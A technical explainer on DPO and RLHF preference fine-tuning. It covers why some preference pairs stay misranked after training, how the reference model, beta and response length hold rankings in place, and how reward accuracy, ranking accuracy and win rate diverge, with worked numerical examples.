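# Why some preference pairs resist fine-tuning and what holds the model in place

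## What does training on preference pairs do, and when does a pair resist it?

Preference fine-tuning is a late stage in training a language model. A developer collects prompts with two responses each, has a person or another model mark the better response, and adjusts the language model to favour responses like the marked ones. For some pairs, the model keeps ranking the worse response above the better one however long training runs. For others, the better response ends up less probable than it was before training.

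### The probability of a response

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. The model writes by drawing a token, appending it and repeating. The probability of a whole response is therefore the product of its token probabilities, each one conditional on the prompt and on the tokens already written. In the notation of Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, this is

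$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{|y|}\pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t}),$$

where x is the prompt, y the response and π the policy, a term from reinforcement learning for the model seen as a probability distribution over responses.

Products of this kind become extremely small. Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models and training software, released the chat model *zephyr-7b-beta* in 2023. In the training log on the model card, the preferred responses start with an average log-probability of about −254. That corresponds to a probability near 10⁻¹¹⁰, which is too small for an ordinary 32-bit number. Logarithms avoid this problem by turning the product into a sum. They also turn ratios into differences, so a response whose log-probability is higher by 1 is 2.7 times as likely, and one whose log-probability is higher by 8 is about 3,000 times as likely.

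Training changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its scores. A loss function measures how far the model is from the desired behaviour, and the gradient gives the rate at which the loss changes with each parameter. A gradient step moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Probabilities sum to one, so a step that makes one response more likely must make others less likely. All responses depend on the same parameters, so a step computed from one response also shifts the probabilities of responses that weren't used to compute it.

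The simplest use of such steps is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the developer supplies example responses and training raises their probability. The loss is minus the log-probability of the example, usually summed over only the response's tokens, so that the model learns to answer prompts rather than write them. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* that SFT on good answers carries no information about relative quality, since the training data never pairs a good answer with a worse one.

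### From comparisons to a reward

A preference pair supplies that comparison. Lambert's *Lecture 2*, from a course on RLHF, gives the example of a request to explain in one sentence why the sky is blue. The preferred response names Rayleigh scattering and says air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. The rejected response says that light interacts with "the atmosphere and stuff". Both are on topic and grammatical, and a model could plausibly produce either.

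The source of the responses affects training. On-policy data are responses sampled from the model in training. Off-policy data come from another source, such as a different model or a public dataset, and may include text that the model in training would almost never write. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO with a recipe that begins by sampling both responses from the model that training will start from, but Rafailov and colleagues expected developers to reuse public datasets in practice. Zephyr's developers did this with UltraFeedback, which contains responses from various models, ranked by GPT-4. Even a dataset that starts out on-policy gradually becomes off-policy if it stays fixed, because training moves the model away from the version that wrote the responses.

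Most methods turn comparisons into numbers with the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each response has a hidden reward r, and that the probability of a judge preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y^+\succ y^-\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here y⁺ is the preferred response, y⁻ is the rejected one, and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a difference of 1 gives 0.73, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. Adding the same constant to both rewards does not change the probability.

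The Bradley-Terry model is convenient but quite restrictive, and Lambert calls it "a useful approximation, not a law of nature". If judges prefer A to B with probability 0.6 and B to C with probability 0.7, the model implies that they prefer A to C with probability of about 0.778. *Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) uses this calculation to show how much the model assumes. Real judges may prefer A to C at a different rate.

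Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the Bradley-Terry model in two steps. The developer first trains a reward model, usually a language model with an added output that produces a single score, by minimising −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) over the pairs. The policy then writes responses of its own, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to maximise

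$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

The reference model, written π_ref, is a frozen copy of the model as it stood before this stage, usually after SFT. The second term uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution has moved from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log\pi(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big].$$

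The KL divergence is the policy's log-probability minus the reference's, averaged over responses the policy generates. If the reference splits its probability evenly between two answers and the policy has moved to 90 and 10 per cent, the divergence is 0.9 × ln 1.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2, or about 0.37. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The coefficient beta sets how much reward is subtracted for each unit of divergence.

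Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on text like its training data, so a policy that drifts too far can get high scores for bad answers. Without a penalty, the policy may also collapse onto a single high-scoring response. Practice now varies. Lambert reports in *Lecture 10* of the same course that several 2026 recipes for models that reason and use tools, including those for GLM-5 and Kimi K3, have no KL penalty to a reference model. Those recipes rely on rewards that a program can check, which are much harder to exploit than a learned reward model.

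### The DPO loss and its three margins

DPO optimizes the same objective without a separate reward model or sampling. The RLHF objective has a known optimal policy for any given reward. Solving that relation for the reward of a response gives β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. This term cancels because the Bradley-Terry model uses only differences between rewards.

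What remains is easiest to read in terms of margins. The policy margin is the log-probability of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one, under the policy. The reference margin is the same difference under the reference model. Subtracting the reference margin from the policy margin gives the relative margin, and the DPO loss on a pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\times(\text{policy margin}-\text{reference margin})\big).$$

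In Lambert's *Lecture 6*, the whole DPO computation takes four lines of code. This simplicity made DPO popular with groups that could not run reinforcement learning at scale, and open models such as Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 still used it in 2025. Lambert thinks DPO produces solid models, but that laboratories with more engineering capacity get higher peak performance from other methods.

Suppose that beta is 0.1 and that the reference model gives the preferred response a log-probability of −60 and the rejected response −52. The reference margin is then −8, so the rejected response is about 3,000 times as likely before training. A pair is pessimistic when, as here, the reference model gives the rejected response the higher probability. The policy starts as a copy of the reference model, so its margin is also −8 and the relative margin is 0. Since σ(0) is 0.5, the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.693.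 Every pair starts at this loss, whether or not the reference model ranks the two responses correctly.

The gradient of the loss on this pair is

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\times\text{relative margin})\,\big[\nabla\log\pi(y^+\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi(y^-\mid x)\big].$$

A step against this gradient combines a push up on the preferred response with a push down on the rejected one. The sigmoid in front is a weight that starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the relative margin grows. If training brings the preferred response to −59 and the rejected one to −55, the policy margin is −4 and the relative margin is 4. The loss falls by a quarter, to −log σ(0.4), or 0.513, and the weight falls to 0.40, but the rejected response is still about 55 times as likely as the preferred one.

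### Three senses of resistance

Training can lead to several outcomes for the same starting pair, and the loss alone does not distinguish them well. The figures below continue the example and all use a reference margin of −8 and a beta of 0.1.

| Outcome | Preferred | Rejected | Policy margin | Relative margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −60 | −52 | −8 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Both responses rise together | −59 | −51 | −8 | 0 | 0.693 |
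| The gap narrows | −59 | −55 | −4 | 4 | 0.513 |
| Both fall, the rejected one faster | −63 | −65 | 2 | 10 | 0.313 |
| The preferred response rises past the rejected one | −50 | −62 | 12 | 20 | 0.127 |

When both responses rise together, the relative margin does not grow, and training has failed by DPO's own standard. When the gap narrows, the relative margin grows but the ranking stays wrong. This is a failure only by a standard outside DPO's loss, which rewards movement relative to the reference model wherever the pair began. When both responses fall and the rejected one falls faster, the ranking comes out right, but the preferred response is about 20 times less likely than before training. Razin and colleagues call this kind of fall likelihood displacement. Only the last row shows what most people would expect preference training to do.

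Each kind of failure has a measure that comes closest to detecting it. For a relative margin that does not grow, it is reward accuracy, the share of pairs on which the relative margin is above zero. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the documentation of a widely used software library, lists reward accuracy among the quantities recorded during training. In work on RLHF, "reward accuracy" usually means the share of pairs on which the separate reward model scores the preferred response higher.

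Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs on which the policy gives the preferred response the higher probability, meaning the policy margin is positive. Chen and colleagues consider it more relevant in practice than reward accuracy, because users receive samples from the policy, not from the ratio of policy to reference. The two measures can disagree in either direction. The pair whose margin narrows to −4 counts as a success for reward accuracy and a failure for ranking accuracy. The opposite is true of a pair whose margin falls from +8 to +5.

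Length can lower ranking accuracy because annotators tend to prefer long responses, which tend to have lower probabilities since each additional token multiplies the probability by a number below one. A 60-token response with a log-probability of −0.8 per token totals −48, so it ranks below a 20-token response at −1 per token, which totals −20, even though the longer response's tokens are more probable on average. Dividing by length reverses the order. Chen and colleagues report both versions but doubt that the normalised one means much in practice, since it is unclear how to sample from length-normalised probabilities.

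Whether the preferred response has become likelier to appear is a question about what the model writes, and here the usual measure is win rate. A judge, human or machine, compares the model's own responses with those of a fixed competitor, the anchor:

$$\text{win rate}=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,\mathbb{E}_{y_0\sim\text{anchor}}\big[P(y\succ y_0\mid x)\big].$$

Zhang and Ranganath prove that win rate, up to an increasing transformation of the preference probability, is the only evaluation that respects both what judges prefer and how often the model produces each response. Reward accuracy and ranking accuracy on a fixed dataset don't account for how often the model produces each response, so they give a pair full weight even if the model would almost never write either one.

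Win rate doesn't reliably show how training affected a single pair. It averages over everything the model writes, so it can rise while a given preferred response becomes less likely, provided that the probability goes to other good responses. The direct check for one pair is to compare the log-probability of the preferred response before and after training. This check is less meaningful for long responses. A model will almost never generate a specific response that has a probability of 10⁻¹¹⁰, so a change in its log-probability matters mostly as a sign of what is happening to similar responses.

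The Zephyr training log shows how far these measures can diverge. At the end of training, reward accuracy on the evaluation pairs was 78 per cent. The logged rewards and log-probabilities imply a beta of 0.1, which gives an average reference margin of about +2.7, a final policy margin of +40.7 and a relative margin of +38. Judged by the relative margin, which is the one the loss uses, training was a large success. Over the same run, the average log-probability of the preferred responses fell from about −254 to −299, and the gap widened only because the rejected responses fell further, from about −257 to −340. The evaluation loss ended at 0.750, above the 0.693 at which it must have started, so the minority of pairs with a negative relative margin must have had margins far below zero. Yet the finished model won 90.6 per cent of its comparisons on AlpacaEval, a benchmark judged by a language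 model.

Chen and colleagues tracked ranking accuracy and win rate through training on Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, with GPT-4 judging 500 responses. Both measures rose while the policy was close to the reference model. As it moved further away, ranking accuracy kept rising but win rate fell, even though the loss on held-out pairs was still falling. A correct ranking on the training pairs is therefore poor evidence about what a heavily trained model will write. Chen and colleagues speculate that pushing the margin too hard damages writing ability acquired in pretraining.

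Possible causes of these failures are the pull of the reference model, close similarity between the two responses, gradients that lower probability, limits on what a model can express, contradictory labels, weak signals in reinforcement learning, and values fixed by earlier training.

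## How often does training fail to reverse a wrong ranking?

Research on this question began in 2024, when Chen and colleagues measured the ranking accuracy of well-known open models on common datasets, using 1,000 examples from each. Most of the preference-tuned models ranked fewer than 60 per cent of pairs correctly, where guessing would get 50 per cent. These included Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat, Google's Gemma 7B IT and two models trained with DPO, Zephyr 7B and Tulu 2 7B.

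### Zephyr before and after DPO

Zephyr's developers released the model from before and after DPO, so comparing the two versions shows what DPO changed. The table gives ranking accuracy as a percentage. The per-token columns divide each log-probability by the length of the response.

| Dataset | Total, before DPO | Total, after DPO | Per token, before DPO | Per token, after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
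| HH-RLHF (crowdworkers compare chatbot answers) | 46.2 | 46.5 | 49.5 | 50.9 |
| Stanford Human Preferences (Reddit votes) | 23.5 | 23.4 | 43.9 | 42.5 |
| Alpaca Farm (four human raters per pair) | 41.5 | 42.1 | 54.5 | 54.3 |
| GPT-J Pairwise (machine-written pairs) | 78.9 | 79.6 | 94.3 | 95.1 |

DPO moved none of these figures by more than 1.4 points. For a share near one half, the standard error on 1,000 pairs is about 1.6 points, so the changes are too small to mean much.

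One weakness of this comparison is that Zephyr's DPO stage used UltraFeedback, which is not among these four datasets. Training greatly widened the margins on data similar to the training set, as the training log of the closely related *zephyr-7b-beta* shows. That change did not carry over to comparisons from other sources.

Chen and colleagues tested Zephyr on UltraFeedback, where it scored 1.5 per cent before DPO and 1.8 per cent after. These low scores come from a much stricter test, in which an example counted as correct only if the model put all four responses to a prompt in the right order. A random order would be right once in 24 attempts, or 4.2 per cent of the time.

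High ranking accuracy does not prove that preference training succeeded, either. GPT-2, a small 2019 model with no preference training, had a per-token ranking accuracy of 81.5 per cent on the GPT-J pairs.

### How length distorts the count

Several of the accuracies based on total probability are below 50 per cent, which is worse than guessing, probably because the preferred responses are longer. On HH-RLHF's test pairs, all 14 models in the comparison, from GPT-2 to the tuned 7-billion-parameter models, scored between 45.5 and 46.7 per cent. Such different models would be unlikely to score so similarly if the quality of the responses decided most of the rankings.

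Dividing by length raises Zephyr's accuracy by about 4 points on HH-RLHF and by about 20 on Stanford Human Preferences. In this table, the choice of measure affects accuracy far more than DPO does. But every model stays below 60 per cent on HH-RLHF and Alpaca Farm by either measure, so length cannot explain the whole result.

In one of the hardest HH-RLHF pairs for Pythia 2.8B, a user has asked about VPN services and says that they will check a review site. The preferred response is a long paragraph of advice on choosing a VPN, and the rejected one is "You're welcome." The reference model's log-probability is 457.6 higher for the short reply. Length alone could account for a gap of that size, since 200 tokens with a log-probability of −2.3 each total −460.

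After DPO, the average loss on this pair over three runs was 3.05, far above the 0.693 at which every pair starts, so training had on average moved the model away from the labeled preference. The label is also doubtful, because "You're welcome." is a reasonable reply at that point and the long response recommends a particular VPN just after stating that it can't recommend one. Chen and colleagues observe more generally that the hard pairs are much longer than the easy ones and have more ambiguous labels.

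### The gap to perfect optimization

Some wrong rankings would remain even after perfect training, because the optimal policy still depends on the reference model. To find out how many, Chen and colleagues computed the ranking accuracy each model would have if training had perfectly optimized the RLHF or DPO objective. This calculation requires the true share of people who prefer each response, so they used Alpaca Farm, whose four votes per pair give an estimate of that share. Because they didn't know the beta used for some models, they tried five values from 0.01 to 10 and took the median result.

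Actual accuracies fell 19 to 59 percentage points short of this ideal. Gemma had the smallest gap, with 54 per cent on the per-token measure against an ideal of 73. Llama 2 Chat had the largest, with 40 per cent on total probability against an ideal of 99.

These gaps probably overstate the failure of training. Four votes give only a rough estimate of people's preferences, and the calculation treats a unanimous vote as 99.9 per cent agreement. If 80 per cent of people prefer a response, four raters will all choose it about 41 per cent of the time, so many of the unanimous pairs may be much closer than the calculation assumes. The ideal also assumes that the model was trained on the test pairs. Many of the models have no documented training data, and some may not have been trained on Alpaca Farm, so the gap may reflect a failure to generalize from the training pairs as well as a failure to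 fit them.

### Following wrong pairs through training

Chen and colleagues avoided the second problem by training their own models and testing each one on the pairs used to train it. They trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with SFT and then DPO on HH-RLHF, using three random seeds for each model. GPT-2 and Pythia trained for five epochs and Llama 2 for one. During training, they sorted a random 1,000 of the pairs into four groups by whether the reference model and the current policy each ranked the pair correctly.

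Developers usually keep the version of a model with the lowest loss on held-out pairs. Most of the GPT-2 and Pythia runs reached their lowest loss after one pass through the data. In the Pythia run that Chen and colleagues describe in detail, training had corrected fewer than 10 per cent of the initially wrong pairs by then. The main results were similar across the three models and their seeds.

A flip rate like this can do little for ranking accuracy. Suppose that a share a of the pairs starts out right, that training corrects a share f of the wrong ones, and that it spoils a share g of the right ones. Ranking accuracy then changes by

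$$\Delta = f\,(1-a) - g\,a.$$

Before any tuning, Pythia 2.8B ranks 46.6 per cent of HH-RLHF's training pairs correctly (a = 0.466). If training corrects 10 per cent of the wrongly ranked pairs (f = 0.1), accuracy rises by 5.3 points, or by less if training also reverses some correct rankings.

The loss still fell steadily. The relative margin grew in every group except the pairs that went from right to wrong. Pairs that stayed wrong therefore moved in the right direction but not far enough, and most of the growth was in pairs that the model already ranked correctly. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only long after the held-out loss had begun to rise, so the models could reverse more of these rankings only with so much training that their predictions on new pairs got worse.

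The experiment used only one dataset. It also used total probabilities, so the wrongly ranked pairs include cases like the VPN example, where the difference in length alone creates an enormous gap. The flip rate could well be higher for pairs of equal length.

### Newer models

The pattern holds only partly for models from 2024 and later. Their overall accuracy is often well above 60 per cent, but they still rank some kinds of pair wrongly most of the time.

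Deng, Feng and Lei (2025), in *AMaPO*, trained four versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B with DPO on UltraFeedback prompts. The models correctly ranked 65 to 82 per cent of pairs from the same distribution as the training data. These figures are final accuracies, not flip rates, so they may include pairs the models already ranked correctly before DPO. They are also not comparable with the 1 to 2 per cent above, because the models had to order only two responses.

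The same models did much worse on RM-Bench, a benchmark that varies the style of the responses as well as their quality. DPO models ranked about 90 per cent of pairs correctly when the preferred response also had the better style, 55 to 59 per cent when the styles were equal, and only 13 to 19 per cent when the preferred response had the worse style. That last result is far below chance, because the models favoured the response with the better style in more than 80 per cent of these pairs. SimPO, a variant of DPO that drops the reference model and compares average log-probabilities per token, ranked 18 to 24 per cent of them correctly.

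Other recent work reports reward accuracy, which measures whether a pair moved in the right direction relative to the reference model, not whether the final ranking is correct. Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO and measured its reward accuracy on held-out pairs. Ties get half credit, so an untrained copy scores exactly 50 per cent. The trained model scored 96 per cent on pairs that contrast a safe answer with a harmful one, 82 to 85 per cent on UltraFeedback, and 66 to 67 per cent on HH-RLHF, where about a third of the held-out pairs did not move in the right direction. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) defines the same quantity and treats it as the prediction implicit in DPO's loss.

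Bhandari and colleagues also found that the pairs a model already ranks confidently can gain the most from further training. They trained a model on UltraFeedback pairs labelled for honesty, sorted held-out honesty pairs by per-token policy margin, and then trained the model on pairs labelled for instruction following. The quarter of honesty pairs with the highest margins gained an average of 1.03 per token, while the quarter with the lowest gained 0.02. This resembles what Chen and colleagues saw in Pythia, although the second stage here had a different objective. The result also depends on the data. When a model was trained on helpfulness and then on harmlessness in HH-RLHF, the most confident helpfulness pairs lost the most.

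Researchers still use flip rates. *Rank-Aware Differentially Private Release of Listwise Preferences for LLM Alignment* (2026) defines an error-to-correct rate, the share of pairs ranked wrongly after SFT that later training corrects. In that paper, Chen, Yu and colleagues added noise to the labels to protect the raters' privacy. Qwen2 0.5B and Mistral 7B corrected more of their errors when the noise fell mainly on medium-quality responses than when it fell equally on all responses.

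### What a wrong ranking means for users

A model could rank every pair in a dataset correctly and still write badly, because ranking only requires scoring existing text. When Chen and colleagues trained Pythia with DPO, win rate stopped tracking ranking accuracy and began to fall within a single pass through the data, before the held-out loss reached its minimum. A developer who stops training at the lowest held-out loss may therefore miss the best win rate.

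Comparisons between finished models also show only a loose connection between ranking accuracy and output quality. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) reports that policies trained on a fixed dataset generally classify pairs better than policies trained on their own fresh samples. Among the policies trained on fixed data, classification accuracy had little correlation with the quality of their responses. In Deng and colleagues' experiments on Mistral 7B, a DPO variant called α-DPO had the highest RM-Bench accuracy, at 58.4 per cent, and won 17.2 per cent of its length-controlled comparisons on AlpacaEval 2. SimPO was slightly less accurate, at 56.5 per cent, but won 21.5 per cent. The two measures can also move together. When Deng and colleagues varied beta in their own method on Llama 3 8B, both rose to a peak and then declined.

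Concentrating on wrong pairs may not produce a better model. In *FocalPO*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) changed the weights in the DPO loss, counting a pair as wrong when its relative margin was negative. Giving wrong pairs more weight produced worse results than ordinary DPO. Giving them less weight raised the length-corrected win rate of Llama 3 8B Instruct from 48.2 to 54.7 per cent. But the comparison was uneven, because the change that favoured wrong pairs altered the loss much more than the one that favoured right pairs. The results suggest that simply weighting wrong pairs more heavily doesn't help, but they are only weak evidence that those pairs aren't worth correcting.

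For long responses, a wrong ranking is weak evidence of what a user will see. Suppose a model answers the VPN user with exactly "You're welcome." once in 100 attempts and writes a long, helpful reply the other 99 times. There are so many possible long replies that each one is far less likely than the short reply. The pair therefore counts as wrong under ranking accuracy, even though the user almost always gets a long, helpful reply.

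When answers are short, the ranking directly affects which one the model gives. If a question can be answered only "Yes" or "No" and the policy margin is −1, a model that samples from its own probabilities gives the wrong answer 2.7 times as often as the right one. The first few words of a longer reply can matter in the same way, because they often determine whether the model refuses a request or complies.

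## How does the reference model hold a ranking in place?

The reference model holds rankings in place in two ways. It shifts the optimum of the training objective, so even perfect training would leave some pairs misranked. It also shrinks the gradient on a pair before the ranking has flipped, so real training often stops well short of that optimum. The size of both effects depends on beta and the reference margin, and the optimum also depends on rater agreement.

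### The optimal policy

For a single prompt, RLHF seeks the distribution π that maximises

$$\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

The reward can go inside the logarithm, because r equals β log exp(r/β). The bracket then becomes −β times the logarithm of π(y | x) divided by π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β). These denominators don't sum to one over all responses, but dividing them by their sum, Z(x), gives a proper distribution:

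$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

The objective now equals β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*). Z(x) does not depend on π, and the KL divergence is zero only when π = π*, so π* is the only optimum.

The optimal policy multiplies each response's probability under the reference model by exp(r/β), where r is the response's reward, and then rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the reference model gives the better one a probability of 10 per cent. If the better answer's reward is higher by 1, the optimal policy gives it a probability of 23 per cent when β is 1, 45 per cent when β is 0.5, and 86 per cent when β is 0.25. A response with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero no matter how high its reward is.

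For a preference pair, Z(x) cancels, and the optimal policy margin is the reference margin plus the difference in rewards divided by beta. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that difference in rewards is the log-odds of the raters' preference. If a is the share of raters who prefer the better response, then

$$\text{optimal margin}=\text{reference margin}+\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{a}{1-a}.$$

Chen and colleagues state this result as a ratio of probabilities and apply it to both RLHF and DPO. For DPO, it follows from minimizing the expected loss, which at a relative margin of m is −a log σ(βm) − (1 − a) log σ(−βm). This loss is smallest where σ(βm) = a, and solving for m gives the last term of the formula.

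The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule written in logarithms. The reference model supplies the prior odds, the raters supply the evidence, and beta sets how much the evidence counts. With a reference margin of −10 and a beta of 0.1, suppose 70 per cent of raters prefer the better response. Their log-odds are 0.85. Dividing by beta gives 8.5, which raises the margin to −1.5, so the ranking is still wrong at the optimum. If 75 per cent prefer it, the added term is 11.0 and the margin becomes +1.0, so the ranking reverses. The threshold for reversal is 73.1 per cent. If raters split evenly, the added term is zero and the optimum keeps the reference margin.

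Let c be the reference model's error on a pair, defined as the log-probability of the rejected response minus that of the preferred one. It is measured in nats, each of which is a factor of 2.7 in probability. The optimal policy ranks the pair correctly only if a, the share of raters who choose the preferred response, is greater than σ(βc). In the pair about VPN services, the reference model gave "You're welcome." a log-probability 457.6 nats higher than that of the long answer. With a beta of 0.01, 99.0 per cent of raters would have to prefer the long answer for the optimal policy to rank it first. With a beta of 0.1, all but about one in 10²⁰ would have to.

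### Why training stops before the ranking turns

Most preference datasets have only one label per pair. If that label stands for every rater, a is 1 and the log-odds are infinite, so the optimal policy would reverse every wrong ranking. Chen and colleagues caution that one vote doesn't mean raters are unanimous, but the DPO loss on a single label is the same either way. How far the policy gets toward this optimum before training ends therefore explains the low flip rates they measured in training.

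A ranking flips when the policy margin reaches zero, which is when the relative margin reaches c. The loss on the pair is then −ln σ(βc). Chen and colleagues prove that the policy ranks a pair correctly if and only if the loss on it is at or below this value. The theorem follows directly from the definition of the loss. It shows how low the loss has to go, but it doesn't show that training can't get there. The table gives this loss for a beta of 0.1.

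| Reference error (nats) | Rejected response starts out likelier by a factor of | Agreement needed at the optimum | Loss when the ranking turns | Gradient weight when it turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 52.5% | 0.644 | 0.475 |
| 10 | 22,000 | 73.1% | 0.313 | 0.269 |
| 20 | 485 million | 88.1% | 0.127 | 0.119 |
| 50 | 5 × 10²¹ | 99.3% | 0.0067 | 0.0067 |

For an error of 50 nats, the gradient weight has fallen to about a seventy-fifth of its starting value of 0.5 by the time the ranking turns. A simple calculation shows what this costs. Suppose that training involves only this pair and that each step moves the margin in proportion to the gradient weight. The number of steps needed is then proportional to

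$$c+\frac{e^{\beta c}-1}{\beta},$$

which is 27 for an error of 10 nats and 1,524 for an error of 50. Five times the distance takes 56 times as many steps.

In Chen and colleagues' training runs, a pair's loss alone did not show whether the model ranked the pair correctly, because that also depended on the reference model's error.

*Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) calls this early loss of gradient "premature satisfaction". In its example, beta is 1, the reference margin is −3 and the policy margin has risen to −1. The relative margin is 2, so the gradient weight is σ(−2), or 0.119, although the rejected response is still 2.7 times as likely as the preferred one. If the loss used the policy margin alone, the weight would be 0.731.

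A beta of 1 is much higher than most developers use, and it makes the effect look larger than it usually is for such small errors. With a beta of 0.1, the same margins give a weight of 0.45, which is hardly a reduction. At common settings, premature satisfaction matters for errors of tens of nats. Errors this large arise easily when one response is longer than the other, since a few dozen extra tokens are enough.

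As Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025) note in *Pre-DPO*, DPO weights pairs almost uniformly early in training. Badly wrong pairs therefore start with as much weight as any others and lose it as the policy moves toward ranking them correctly. Cha and Cho (2025), in *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation*, argue that DPO gives almost no gradient on a pair if the reference model assigns the preferred response a very low probability. But their calculation assumes a policy margin near zero, and a policy that starts as a copy of the reference model has a margin far from zero on such a pair.

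Cha and Cho similarly argue that in RLHF the penalty on a response grows without limit as its probability under the reference model approaches zero. This is correct in the limit, but the penalty grows slowly. Raising a response's probability from one in a million to one in two adds a penalty of 13.1 times beta, or 1.3 units of reward at a beta of 0.1, which a strong reward can outweigh.

### What beta does

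Beta has two opposing effects in DPO. The formula above shows its effect on the optimal policy. A smaller beta multiplies the raters' log-odds by a larger number, so the optimal policy moves further from the reference model and reverses more rankings.

Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, tested this by training two 7-billion-parameter models on UltraFeedback with a range of betas. The models were Tulu 2 7B and the SFT version of Mistral 7B from which Zephyr was made. The table gives their ranking accuracy on held-out pairs and their length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, which compares their responses with GPT-4's and corrects for the judge's preference for long answers.

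| Beta | Mistral: ranking accuracy | Mistral: win rate | Tulu 2: ranking accuracy | Tulu 2: win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 43.5% | 7.6% | 43.9% | 8.5% |
| 0.1 | 49.5% | 14.0% | 46.2% | 9.4% |
| 0.05 | 51.3% | 13.3% | 48.3% | 10.0% |
| 0.02 | 54.4% | 16.1% | 53.6% | 10.5% |
| 0.01 | 60.5% | 16.3% | 60.5% | 7.9% |
| 0.005 | 70.4% | 12.4% | 68.0% | Degenerate output |

Each reduction in beta raised ranking accuracy, by about 21 points in total for each model. Reward accuracy changed little over the same range, from 71.8 to 76.6 per cent for Mistral and from 77.3 to 75.0 per cent for Tulu 2. The models learned the direction of the preferences about equally well at every setting, but with a lower beta they moved further in that direction and so overcame more of the reference model's errors. Zephyr's developers used a beta of 0.1, which helps explain why DPO changed its rankings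 so little.

Win rates peaked at a beta of 0.01 for Mistral and 0.02 for Tulu 2, and then fell. Liu and colleagues found that a smaller beta concentrated large changes on a few tokens. Among common tokens, the end-of-sequence token, which the model uses to stop writing, had the largest drop in probability, so models trained with a small beta wrote longer responses. The KL penalty applies to whole responses and doesn't prevent extreme changes in individual tokens.

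Beta also affects the size of the training steps. It multiplies the gradient of the DPO loss, and at the start of training the derivative with respect to the relative margin is −β/2. Halving beta therefore halves the first step. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, measured this on Qwen3 4B with plain stochastic gradient descent, which applies the gradient without rescaling it. The ratio of the initial gradient to beta stayed constant to within about 2 per cent over a twentyfold range of beta.

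At a fixed learning rate, then, a very small beta can leave the model almost where it started. Kruzhilov models this by assuming that training effectively stops on a pair when the derivative falls below some tolerance t. The relative margin it reaches is

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\!\left(\frac{\beta}{t}-1\right)\qquad\text{for }\beta>2t.$$

If beta is below 2t, the gradient is too small from the outset and the model stays in what Kruzhilov calls a dead zone. The margin peaks when beta is about 4.6t and declines above that. His runs fitted this pattern, with t at about 0.0006 and the peak at a beta of about 0.0028. The KL divergence from the reference model was 0.83 per token at a beta of 0.002 and 0.54 at 0.01, while at the smallest betas the model barely moved from the reference.

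Because of these two effects, lowering beta slows the reversal of mild errors but can speed up the reversal of severe ones. By the same simple calculation, with plain gradient descent at a fixed learning rate, lowering beta from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies the steps needed to reverse an error of 10 nats by about 7.5. For an error of 50 nats, it cuts the steps by a quarter, because the smaller beta keeps the gradient from fading.

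Many developers train with AdamW, an optimizer that rescales each step by the recent size of the gradients. This cancels much of beta's effect on step size until beta becomes very small, which is probably one reason experiments at ordinary settings tend to show only beta's effect on the optimum. Liu and colleagues' ranking accuracies show no sign of a dead zone down to a beta of 0.005.

Kruzhilov solves this by dividing the DPO loss by beta and subtracting a constant. This leaves the optimum unchanged and removes beta from the front of the gradient, so the learning rate alone sets the initial step size. It also makes losses easier to compare across betas. In two of his runs on UltraFeedback, one with a beta of 0.01 and the other with twice the beta and half the learning rate, the ordinary DPO losses on held-out data were nearly identical, but the KL divergences differed by a factor of about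 three and the AlpacaEval 2 win rates by about 14 points. A lower ordinary loss at a different beta is therefore not evidence that training has reversed more rankings.

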